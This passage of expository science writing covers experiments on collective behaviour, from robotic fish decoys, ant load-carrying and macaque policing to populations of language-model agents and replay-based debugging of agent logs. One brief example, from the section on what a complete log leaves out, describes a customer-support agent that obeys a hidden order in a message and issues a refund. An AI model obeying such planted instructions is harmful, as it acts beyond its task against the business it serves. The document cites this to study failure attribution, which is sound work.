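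Group size can't explain the shift, because the total stayed at 16. But the experiment replaced four animals that preferred the dark with four robots that preferred the light, so removing the animals and adding the robots could each have contributed. Repeating the test with robots that preferred the dark would show how much of the shift came from the robots' preference.

### Replica fish and the need for more than one

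In an experiment with a simulated predator, Ward and colleagues used replica fish to lead shoals of sticklebacks, and compared one replica with several. They found a quorum response, which they couldn't have detected with a single replica. The table illustrates two rules with invented numbers. Under the first, independent copying, each replica has a 20% chance of drawing a fish along. The second, a quorum rule, uses the formula for nest-choosing ants, with T = 2 and k = 4.

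| Replicas | Independent copying | Quorum response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 84% |

Someone who tested only one replica might conclude from the 6% that fish don't accept replicas as companions, although they would readily follow three.

Live fish with altered behaviour can serve the same purpose. In *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members*, researchers mixed healthy sticklebacks with others that reacted differently to danger because they had tapeworms, and then simulated a bird attack. When infected fish were in the majority, the healthy ones behaved more like them. The fitted steepness k was 3.5 for escape behaviour and 3.1 for time spent in the dangerous part of the tank, whereas a proportional response would give about 1. Infected fish are more convincing companions than replicas, but researchers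 can't control the fish's behaviour.

It is hard to show that an animal takes a decoy for a companion. *Zebrafish response to a robotic replica in three dimensions* compares several ways of moving a replica. Transfer entropy was higher from replica to fish than from fish to replica when the replica moved in three dimensions, but not when it moved in two. However, the fish did not spend significantly more time shoaling with any version of the replica than in the control condition. A decoy can therefore affect how a fish moves without attracting it, so researchers should measure both effects.

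A decoy may seem less like a member of the group if it ignores its companions, but if it always follows them, researchers can't tell whether it leads. As a compromise, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, used a robotic lure that alternated between following a zebrafish shoal's decisions and going against them.

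### One live fish in a robotic school

An unresponsive decoy helps researchers isolate one animal's behaviour. In a real school, the neighbours a fish responds to also respond to it. *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (Grigoryan, Romano and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a 2021 experiment that removed this feedback by surrounding a single live neon tetra with four robotic fish.

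The robots hung from a rotating dish and moved together around the tank at 1 centimetre per second, whatever the live fish did. Each tetra swam with the robots for 30 minutes, then for another 20 minutes in which a robotic predator was either in view or not. The experimenters recorded how long each fish spent in front of the robots, behind them, among them or on either side. They tested 20 fish in each condition.

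Grigoryan and colleagues then replaced the tetra with a simulated fish and tried 100,000 random settings of each of several models. Without the predator, three standard models of attraction, repulsion and alignment came close to the real fish's use of positions in only 62, 41 and 98 of those settings. Small changes to a successful setting usually ruined the match. A new model, in which the fish also steers towards a preferred position, which it changes regularly, succeeded in 14,892 settings.

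This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the new model's preferred positions are drawn using the frequencies measured in the real fish. Its inputs therefore already contain much of the pattern that the other models have to produce. A fairer test would estimate the preferences from some fish and predict the positions of others. Still, the result suggests that a fish's place in a school may be partly a choice and not just a by-product of keeping its distance from its neighbours.

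The experiment can show how a fish positions itself around others, but not how its choices affect a school, because the robots could not respond. *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics* describes a similar design, in which researchers add a third robotic male to test whether a female crab compares males with each other, as lone ants compare nest sites.

### A mechanical leader for ants

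Longhorn crazy ants carry food together when it is too heavy for one ant. An ant that has just joined often knows the way to the nest and pulls towards it, while the others adjust to the force they feel through the load. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues used a robot to imitate a newly joined ant and tested whether groups respond most near a critical point.

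The researchers gave the ants silicone rings coated with cat food. They attached each ring to a rod that turned on a pivot, so the ants could only swing it back and forth along an arc. They varied the number of ants by changing the size of the ring. Without any push, groups of 2 to 4 ants moved the load erratically, while groups of 30 or more swung it steadily. Groups of 15 to 20 swung the load but sometimes slowed down or turned back.

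The robot pushed against the direction of movement as the load passed the point nearest the nest. To compare group sizes, the researchers used pushes of about 0.3 millinewtons, as strong as two or three ants. They defined susceptibility as

χ = | ⟨θ with push⟩ − ⟨θ without push⟩ |

where θ is the load's angle 5 seconds after the push has ended, and the angle brackets mean an average over trials. It was highest for the groups that averaged 18 ants, and lower for those that averaged 3, 34 and 54. The smallest groups gave way at once but soon wandered off again, and the largest mostly carried on as before. Groups of intermediate size turned and kept to the new direction.

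In the researchers' model, each ant switches between pulling and lifting, depending on the force it feels. Steady movement appears when

f₀N / (2F) > 1

where N is the number of ants, f₀ the pull of one ant and F a measure of how weakly ants respond to the force they feel. With the values in the simulations, f₀ = 2.8 and F = 28, the threshold is 20 ants, which is also where the simulated response peaks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had raised F from the value of 10 used in earlier work, partly to allow for jerks from the robot. With F = 10 and the same pull per ant, the threshold would be about 7. But the measured peak does not depend on the model, and it occurred at about the size where movement without a push changed from erratic to steady.

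This experiment tests criticality more directly than the studies of starlings and midges, which estimated susceptibility from correlations between the animals' movements. A shared gust of wind can produce such correlations, but not a consistent difference between loads that the robot pushed and loads that it did not. The ant groups also covered both sides of the transition, unlike the wild midge swarms.

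With only four group sizes tested, the peak could lie anywhere between 3 and 34 ants. The decline in large groups is expected, because the same push is weaker relative to the combined pull of more ants. The case for a peak therefore depends on the weak response of the smallest groups, which had the fewest trials (31 across all strengths of push, compared with 260 for the largest). It also depends on measuring the response after 5 seconds, since the smallest groups responded readily at first.

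Groups carrying food in nature also usually have about 20 ants, which suggests that the ants benefit from being easy to steer. To test this, researchers would have to compare how quickly groups of different sizes bring the same food home.

### Removing the males that stop fights

Removing animals can show whether a group depends on them. Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, borrowed the knockout experiment from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. They temporarily removed three of the four adult males from the macaque group that supplied the power scores. These three males and the top-ranking female did most of the policing, but the researchers left the female in place because removing her might have disrupted the ranking among females.

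On randomly chosen days, about once every two weeks, the males spent ten hours indoors, where they could still see and hear the others. The researchers observed the group for 78 hours without the males and 156 hours with them. They predicted that general behaviour would stay the same if policing affected only the fights in which the males stepped in, and that other animals would police more if they could take over the role. If neither was true, they expected aggression to rise and friendly behaviour to fall.

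The results fitted the last prediction. The macaques fought about seven times an hour with or without the males, but without them more animals joined attacks that others had started, and biting increased. The share of fights followed by friendly contact fell from 25% to 17%, and the macaques groomed and played less.

No other animal clearly replaced the males. Impartial interventions made up a larger share of the total for 20 animals and a smaller share for eight, but this difference was not statistically significant. The interventions were also no more likely to end a fight than before.

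*Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) examined how the removals changed the networks of grooming, play, sitting in contact and sitting nearby. Removing an animal removes its links even if the other animals behave as before. If A grooms with B and with a policing male, removing the male leaves A with one partner. If A then stops grooming with B, only that second loss is a change in behaviour. The researchers therefore deleted the three males from the data for ordinary days and compared the resulting networks with those from days when the males were absent.

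After this correction, the remaining animals still had significantly fewer grooming and play partners without the males. They had no fewer partners for sitting in contact or nearby, but two animals that both sat near a third were more likely to sit near each other. In grooming, play and sitting in contact, animals also associated more with others that had a similar number of partners. Flack and colleagues infer that policing lets macaques mix more with animals other than their usual companions.

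Low-ranking animals attacked higher-ranking ones less often after the removals, which counts against a contest for the vacant ranks as the cause of these effects. Observations began two hours after each removal to let stress subside. Aggression did not rise when vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female, which suggests that losing just any group member is not enough to raise it.

However, removing one unimportant female is a weak comparison for removing three large, powerful males. In *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch*, one family of rhesus macaques became more aggressive and vigilant after losing its senior female, while two other families showed no significant change. So losing a prominent animal can disturb its close companions even if it was not the group's top-ranking female.

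The best control would be to remove three equally powerful males that did not police, but the group had no such males. Flack argues that power and policing go together because only exceptionally powerful animals can intervene with almost no risk to themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the group depended on these males, and gives good but indirect evidence that it depended on their policing. That evidence is stronger because the males did not receive an unusual amount of grooming or connect otherwise separate parts of the networks. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* cautions that policing may stabilize only societies in which power is similarly concentrated.

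### Adaptation and small samples

The length of a removal affects what it can show. Ten hours may be too short for another macaque to take up policing, so the result does not rule out redundancy over weeks or months. A longer absence would give others time to take over, but also time to fight over the vacant ranks. In *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, researchers removed one monk parakeet from a stable captive group, waited for the rest to settle, and then put it back. They did this in four groups, removing birds of different ranks.

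Animals may also get used to an intervention, as the golden shiners did to Schreckstoff. Flack and colleagues chose removal days at random partly to prevent this. Halloy and colleagues avoided it by testing each cockroach only once.

Experiments on whole groups seldom have many independent replicates. The macaque analysis compared 45 animals with and without the males, but all of them lived in one group, so a single bad fight could affect many of them. The ants came from two nests on one campus, so the hundreds of pushes are stronger evidence of how those colonies respond than of how the species does.

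Studies with robots face similar limits. *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* notes that few biologists and roboticists have studied swarms together, and such studies typically use one or very few robots. *Beyond Bio-Inspired Robotics* lists long experiments and inconsistent results among the difficulties.

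## The same kinds of measurement on populations of AI agents

Researchers can also fly a group made up only of robots and analyse their tracks as they would a flock's. They already know the interaction rule because they programmed it. Studies of language-model agents resemble the animal studies less, because most of these agents have no position or heading. Researchers instead record which option each agent chooses.

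### Ten drones and an intruder

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten small four-rotor drones outdoors. Each drone adjusted its course to two neighbours, using rules modelled on those biologists measured in schooling fish. One setting controlled how strongly a drone matched its neighbours' headings, and another controlled how strongly it turned towards them. The experiment resembles the Vicsek simulation, but the researchers varied the strength of alignment instead of the noise, which came from wind and radio delays.

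In simulations with weak alignment, the drones stayed together but flew in different directions. With strong alignment, they flew as a school. Polarization fluctuated most at the boundary between the two states. With 20 simulated drones, the boundary was sharper, but the drones needed about twice as much alignment to cross it. Outdoors, the researchers kept attraction constant and raised the alignment setting from 0.025 to 0.4. The real drones crossed the boundary at settings between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas the simulated drones' fluctuations peaked between 0.05 and 0.075. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute most of this shift to their simplified model of how a drone flies. One outdoor measurement in the middle of the transition did not fit the trend, probably because the researchers had little data there.

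They then sent an eleventh drone towards the group as an intruder, as other researchers have thrust a fake predator at fish. The group turned, spread out and realigned within seconds. Outdoors, the intruder visibly lowered polarization at settings between 0.1 and 0.2, which fits the idea that a group is most responsive near a transition. But each drone was programmed to react to the intruder on its own, so the drones would have turned even if they had ignored each other. A better test would let only one or two drones detect the intruder and measure how far their reaction spreads.

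### The majority force

A nest-hunting ant becomes more likely to commit to a site as more ants gather there. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured the same kind of response in language-model agents. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, varying the size of the group and how its members were split between two options.

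At the start, half the agents support each option. A program repeatedly picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and the option each supports, and asks it to choose one. The agent has no memory and no instruction to agree with anyone. The options are meaningless letters because the models strongly prefer some words, such as "yes" over "no". The program also swaps the two letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

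Let m be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if all support the first and −1 if all support the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If it is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably the agent joins the majority. The same formula describes an atom in the simplest model of a magnet, in which every atom feels the average direction of all the others.

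Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so that m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that option almost exactly 60% of the time, and the lead barely changes. With β = 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time and the lead grows, while with β = 0.5, the agent chooses it 55% of the time and the lead shrinks. A lasting majority can therefore form only if β is greater than 1.

Full agreement requires a stronger force. With β = 2, the group settles where about 2% of agents support the minority option at any moment. In a group of 30 that is less than one agent on average, so the group soon becomes unanimous. In a group of 1,000 it is about 20 agents, and unanimity would require nearly all of them to switch at about the same time. The requirement is roughly

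β > ½ · ln N

which is the point at which the average number of dissenters falls below one. It works out at 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, while the force needed for full agreement rose. The point where the two meet marks the largest group that can agree in a reasonable time. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When the researchers let groups split along lines of disagreement, a group of 150 Llama agents split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to stay together.

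The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 with the same main result. "Human scale" in the title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with roughly 150 to 200 others. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents only saw one another's choices. The two numbers measure different things, so it means little that one is larger.

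The food-carrying ants are a more informative comparison. They move more steadily in larger groups because their pulls add up. The agents respond to a proportion, which does not grow with the group, so adding agents does not steady the group in this way.

Group size can change which option a group chooses, as well as whether it agrees. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can strengthen or overturn individual agents' biases, or create new ones, and that these effects do not change in proportion to the number of agents.

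Researchers have also tried the equivalent of adding a decoy and then removing it. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by De Marzo and others in which a few agents stubbornly supported an opinion that the rest were inclined to reject. The rest adopted it and kept it after the stubborn agents had gone. This can happen because, when the majority force is well above 1, a large majority for either option sustains itself, even if the agents mildly prefer the other one.

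### Does the limit come from reading a long list?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the majority force weakens in large groups because of the social nature of the question and not because models count poorly. An agent in a group of 500 has to read a list of 499 choices, so they tested counting separately by giving the same models a string made up of two different letters and asking which was more frequent. When the letters were almost evenly balanced in a string of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow the majority even in groups of 20.

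Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that the limit is perceptual after all. Itkin repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models, some of them newer. GPT-4o always followed a clear majority, such as 75% to 25%, however long the list was, but its response to narrow majorities weakened in longer lists. When Itkin added the totals for each option to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed even narrow majorities almost perfectly without the totals.

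Biologists similarly ask whether a starling responds to six or seven neighbours because that is its rule or because it can't keep track of more. Giving the agent the totals is a stronger test than a separate counting task, because it changes what the agent has to work out but leaves the decision the same. But Itkin also reports that GPT-4o identified the more common opinion equally well in short and long lists when that was the only question, so the model does not have trouble reading the list. One explanation that fits both studies is that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked only for its own choice.

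The two studies also define the limit differently. Itkin defines it as the group size at which β falls to 1 and even a lasting majority disappears, which gives much larger limits, such as about 900 for GPT-4o. For a DeepSeek model, β stayed near 1.9 at every size, which Itkin counts as no limit. Under the stricter formula of De Marzo and colleagues, a β of 1.9 is enough for full agreement among only about 45 agents. A larger group would keep a strong majority indefinitely but would rarely become unanimous.

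### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

When golden shiners startle, researchers have to infer from recordings how each fish responded to the neighbours it could see. With a language model, they can measure the response directly by repeatedly giving it a prompt that describes a situation. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) does this for agents that decide whether to share a social media post. The prompt contains the post, the number of accounts the agent follows (k), and the number of those accounts that support the post (m). The agent answers yes or no.

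The researchers asked the model Mistral 7B each question 200 times and used the fraction of yes answers as the response function f(m, k). They did this for four political posts and for agents with 1 to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

The agents' threshold for sharing was neither a fixed number of neighbours nor a fixed fraction of them, the two rules that researchers had compared in shiners. The table gives the point at which an agent has a 50% chance of sharing, with ranges across the four posts.

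| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini consider this consistent with the finding that group size alters the majority force. The effects differ, though, because a weaker majority force makes choices more random, while here a small minority of contacts becomes enough to persuade a well-connected agent.

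To predict a whole cascade, the researchers also had to allow for repeated exposure, because an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more of its contacts shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact has shared, 20% after the second and 50% after the third, the chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 64%.

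They then ran cascades among 1,000 language-model agents on three kinds of network. Two had random links, averaging two or five contacts per agent, and the third had a few highly connected hubs. Simulations that replaced each agent with random draws from f(m, k) closely reproduced the cascades, including the share of initial sharers at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. The researchers had expected this because the post, m and k are the only information each agent has. For a post about defunding the police, though, the agents' cascades spread slightly earlier than predicted.

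The predictions failed when the researchers averaged the response over all the numbers of contacts in a network, so that only the fraction of sharing contacts mattered. On the network with hubs, they predicted from this average that a handful of initial sharers could make a post spread widely. With the full response function, between 4% and 13% of the agents had to share it first. Most agents in that network had three to five contacts, but the average gave 94% of the weight to agents with ten or more, which are easier to persuade when the same fraction of their contacts share.

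The error can go in either direction. A post supporting gun ownership persuaded 82% of agents when one of their three contacts had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On the sparsest network, averaging hid this strong response and missed a cascade that reached most of the agents. Measuring one agent in a large group and applying its response to everyone, as a study of a fully connected group would, usually increased the error. Averaging causes no error when every agent has the same number of contacts, so studies of such groups could not have revealed the problem.

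The results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The agents had no memory and no information about who had shared the post. If either mattered, the response function would need more variables, and the number of queries needed to measure it would grow quickly.

### Separating shared bias from influence

Agents that agree may have influenced each other, or they may all have favoured the same answer from the start. As with the umbrellas in the rain, the agreement may have a common cause, which here is the model's own preference. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by placing copies of one model on a square grid. Each agent is in state "yes" or "no", sees the states of its four nearest neighbours, and reports which state it would like to have.

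De Nobili fitted the answers with a formula from the physics of magnets:

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = 2 · (h + Jk)

Here k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", J is the influence of each neighbour, and h is the model's own bias. The study varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. It also varied the width of the grid, from 10 to as many as 35 agents, to apply finite-size scaling, the method physicists had used on midge swarms. In half the runs, the program swapped the words "yes" and "no" to reveal the bias.

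| | Growth of peak susceptibility with grid width (exponent) | Neighbour influence, J | Own bias, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 0.35 at the lowest temperature | 2.8 at the lowest temperature |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 | about 0 | 2.7, falling quickly to near 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.3, falling slowly |
| Ising magnet at its critical point | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

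In all three models, bias was much stronger than the influence of any one neighbour. For Llama at the lowest temperature, the formula gives a 94% chance of answering "yes" even when all four neighbours say "no". The group would look unanimous even though its members had hardly affected one another.

An exponent can be misleading. Phi-4-mini's matches that of a magnet at its critical point, but its agents barely respond to their neighbours, so De Nobili dismisses the match as a coincidence. Mistral's exponent may simply result from pooling runs that used the original words, where alignment was nearly complete, with runs that swapped the words, where it was only about half as strong. Pooling two such sets produces a variance that does not shrink as the grid grows. The susceptibility formula multiplies this variance by the number of agents, so it would give an exponent of 2 even if neighbours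 had no influence on each other.

The choice of words probably exaggerated the bias. De Marzo and colleagues avoided "yes" and "no" because models strongly favour "yes", and De Nobili acknowledges that other prompts can greatly change the balance between h and J. Comparing h with the influence of a single neighbour also understates the neighbours' combined influence, since four of them together can offset half of Llama's bias.

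De Nobili concludes that agreement among copies of a model is good evidence only when influence outweighs bias. Shared bias does undermine that evidence, because it is a correlated error that adding more agents cannot average out. But agents that agree because they copied each other don't provide independent evidence either. Agreement would be informative only if the agents had different information or made different mistakes.

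### A social temperature for agents that exchange arguments

The agents in the studies above see only choices or counts. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied over 10,000 groups whose members also exchanged short written arguments. Most groups had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds. The researchers varied the model, the question and the network of contacts. Some questions were mathematical, with a correct answer, and others were political statements. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and its prompt labelled each of its contacts as friendly or unfriendly.

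El and colleagues inferred a rule from records of behaviour, as in the macaque studies of who joins fights. In this rule, the chance that an agent supports an option depends on its own inclination and on the opinions of its contacts, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. They then tested the rule on new questions. Most opinions do not change from one round to the next, so the researchers used a score that gives changes and non-changes equal weight. Always predicting no change for the next round scores 50%.

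The fitted rule scored between 75% and 86%. When predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone, it scored 61% to 77%, compared with 53% to 65% for assuming that opinions never change. It also worked on kinds of network that the researchers had not used to fit it. In groups of 64 that mixed two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, it scored about 80% for the next round. Groups with identical members, questions and networks often ended differently, which limits how well any such rule could do.

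Without the influence of contacts, the rule did little better than chance for three of the four main models. This seems to contradict De Nobili's finding that neighbours hardly matter, but the two studies differed. El and colleagues' agents read reasons as well as choices, and their starting inclinations differed from one another, so a single shared bias could not explain their behaviour. The studies also used mostly different models, which may matter too.

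El and colleagues added a "social temperature" to the fitted rule to find out how close the groups were to a transition. At a temperature of 1, the simulated agents follow the fitted rule unchanged, and at higher temperatures they respond more randomly to their contacts. The researchers simulated the groups at 41 temperatures and defined the critical temperature as the one at which the group's overall opinion fluctuated most. The fitted groups were below it, on the ordered side. This fits the behavior of the real agents, which usually began with weak opinions and became more certain as they talked, ending in consensus or in two opposed camps.

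The method is similar to Daniels and colleagues' estimate of the macaques' distance from a critical point, and it has the same weakness, because the transition exists only in the fitted model. Nobody has yet made El and colleagues' agents more random and checked whether their consensus breaks down at the predicted point.

The groups also improved their answers to mathematical questions. Initial majorities that were wrong switched to the correct answer more often than correct ones switched to a wrong answer, and in the fitted rule, contacts with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one. On political statements, which have no correct answer, opinions tended to drift toward the political right. Interaction can therefore move a group away from its initial majority on both kinds of question, but whether the change is an improvement can be measured only on the mathematical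 ones.

### Noise from a die

In the Vicsek model, the programmer adds noise to every heading. Animals have their own sources of variation, and researchers usually treat whatever their model can't predict as noise. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, asked where a language-model agent's noise could come from. Each agent saw only its own state and those of its neighbours, and had no memory or messages. Wang compared Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and varied only the source of randomness.

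Wang first told each model that it was an atom in a magnet at a given temperature. A real atom would usually take the more probable direction but sometimes the other one. Every model always chose the more probable direction, at every temperature, even when its written reasoning contained the correct probabilities. When an outside program supplied a random number, the models' choices matched those probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature changed the wording of the answers but not how often a model chose the less probable direction.

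The next task required some noise. Agents on a triangular grid each take one of three roles, and two neighbours in the same role count as a conflict. The goal, stated in the prompt, is for no agent to have a conflict. Suppose one of an agent's six neighbours shares its role, two have the second role and three have the third. The agent has one conflict if it keeps its role and two or three if it switches. If every agent chooses the role with the fewest conflicts, the group can get stuck in a local optimum, an arrangement that no single change improves although a better one exists.

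Wang offered the agents a die whose weights they could set, without saying when to use it. Claude Opus 5.5 left the local optimum after a roll in 21 of 96 queries, and the other three models almost never did. Without the die, none of them left. On average, Claude's weights were 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for the switch that adds one conflict and 0.003 for the one that adds two. Claude's behaviour resembles thermal noise but doesn't follow its formula. The first two weights correspond to a magnet at a temperature of about 1, but at that temperature the third would be about 0.09.

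These single-agent measurements predicted what groups would do, much as f(m, k) predicted cascades. A simulation based on them gave groups of 81 Claude agents a 94% chance of removing every conflict from the grid within 40 rounds, and groups of the other models at most 8%. The Claude groups succeeded after 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and 34 from another, while groups of the other models were stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Claude's agents also stopped rolling once they had no conflicts, whereas a magnet hot enough to escape a poor arrangement would later lose a good one. The difference between single agents is well supported, but the success on the grid was observed in only two runs.

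In a second task, closer to animal movement, 12 agents moved around a circular three-lane track, some in each direction. The Claude agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes with or without the die, because their answers already varied when the same situation came up again. The GPT-6.2 Astra agents gave nearly the same answer each time and formed one-way lanes only in a run with the die. The die slowed the Claude agents down. From one starting arrangement, their lanes settled after 72 rounds with the die and 49 without it.

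## How records of AI agents differ from animal data

Cameras lose starlings that overlap in a picture, and nearly half the baboons in the Kenyan troop have no recorded track. By contrast, the software that runs language-model agents can store every prompt, reply and action, with its time and author. Researchers can also restart an agent from a saved state, remove it or replace it, which avoids most of the difficulties of taking macaques out of their group. These capabilities make experiments easier, but they help less with methods that infer influence from recordings, because groups of agents have common causes of behavior that animal groups lack.

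### What a complete log leaves out

If an agent reads three messages and then changes its answer, the log contains all three but doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether the agent would have changed its answer anyway. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, investigated this in debates where three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. In a control condition, the agents had the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier answers.

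The reasons an agent writes down are poor evidence of what changed its answer. Batra and colleagues took cases in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the point where it had read the messages but written nothing, and forced it to answer at once. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer matched the agent's eventual answer in 65% of the debate cases and 22% of the control cases. The figures were 52% and 35% for a Llama model, and 49% and 13% for a Gemma model. In many debates, then, the model favoured its new answer before it wrote any reasons.

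Researchers edited the messages to find which parts had an effect. With Qwen, a message containing only the other agent's answer multiplied the odds that the reader would choose that answer over its own earlier one by 1.8. A message containing the reasoning but no stated answer multiplied them by 3.7. Labelling another agent's response as the reader's own earlier one, without changing its text, also raised the odds, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7 depending on the model. Experimenters therefore need to control the labels on messages carefully, as they do the scent on robot cockroaches in animal experiments.

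Readers of a log can also blame the wrong step. In an example from Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden order to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund one step later. The refund is the visible failure, but the decision to obey caused it. Shah reports that even the best language models correctly identify the decisive step from logs of failed runs only about 14% of the time.

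### Rerunning agents from a saved state

An experimenter can test whether a step was decisive by changing it and running the agents again. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes this as the standard way to measure what an event in a multi-agent log caused. Shah's procedure for doing this was designed for a single agent.

1. Restore exactly what the agent had before it at the chosen step, including its instructions, tools and message history.
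2. Change one thing, such as a message, the result of a tool or the agent's action. Alternatively, change nothing and let the agent decide again.
3. Run everything after that step again, many times.
4. Compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the change.

The repetitions are necessary because a model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a sampling temperature of 0. Rounding errors depend on how many requests the server handles at once. Someone who compared a single altered rerun with the original recording could mistake this variation for an effect of the alteration. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine, with a fixed random seed, repeated its answers exactly.

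Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to change the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still makes a difference. When a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible. Causation entropy has the same flaw when it credits each of two neighbours with the whole bit of information. Shah handles such failures by averaging each step's effect over all combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure that required two mistakes, this gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

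A group of AI agents can be restarted from a saved state and run a hundred times, whereas a biologist can't return a school of fish to the moment before a startle. Those hundred runs are evidence only about that one state, just as hundreds of pushes on two ant colonies are evidence only about those two colonies. Restarting the agents doesn't undo actions in the outside world, such as a payment or an email, so Shah used simulated tools.

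### Two agents and one news feed

Suppose a feed publishes a headline about a company every minute, randomly good or bad. Agent A reads each headline immediately. It answers "buy" to good news and "sell" to bad news 90% of the time, and does the opposite otherwise. Agent B follows the same rule but receives each headline a minute late. The agents never communicate.

B's answer matches the one A gave a minute earlier 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). As in the chain of three animals, this gives a transfer entropy of 0.32 bits from A to B. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0, so an analyst would conclude that A leads B.

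Now suppose that B never sees the feed and copies A's last answer 82% of the time. The two agents' answers would have exactly the same statistics as before. No one could tell the two situations apart by analyzing the answers alone, however long the record. As with the rain and the umbrellas, including the common cause in the analysis would help only if someone had recorded it.

Replay lets an experimenter separate them without a record of every possible cause. The experimenter saves the state of both agents just before good news arrives, then reruns the next two minutes 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a bad headline shown only to A. The table gives the expected share of reruns in which B answers "buy".

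| | A sees the real headline | A sees the altered headline |
|---|---|---|
| B reads the late feed | 90% | 90% |
| B copies A | 76% | 24% |

Altering A's input in a rerun changes A's answer, and it also changes B's if B copies A rather than reading the feed. The altered headline serves the same purpose as the coin toss that decides when a starling dives. But the rerun has to include any effect the agents can have on the feed. If A's purchases can make news, replaying the recorded headlines would remove a real way for A to influence B.

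### Shared weights and shared mistakes

Copies of one model have a common cause inside them, in addition to outside ones such as a news feed. They share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and often the same prompt. The agents in De Nobili's grids, for example, agreed mainly because each copy had the same bias. Members of an animal species share many genes, but each has its own body and history.

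The same thing can happen with movement. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a plane where they played the Prisoner's Dilemma with others nearby. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting agents tended to drift left, and cooperating agents towards the upper right. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that the model itself is biased towards these directions in such situations.

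A group made up mostly of defectors would therefore have a higher polarization even if its members ignored one another. Subtracting the mean velocity would not fully solve the problem, because where cooperators cluster, neighbours would deviate from the mean in the same direction and so appear correlated. Giving each agent a map rotated by a random angle would remove the shared preference, just as De Marzo and colleagues swapped letters at random.

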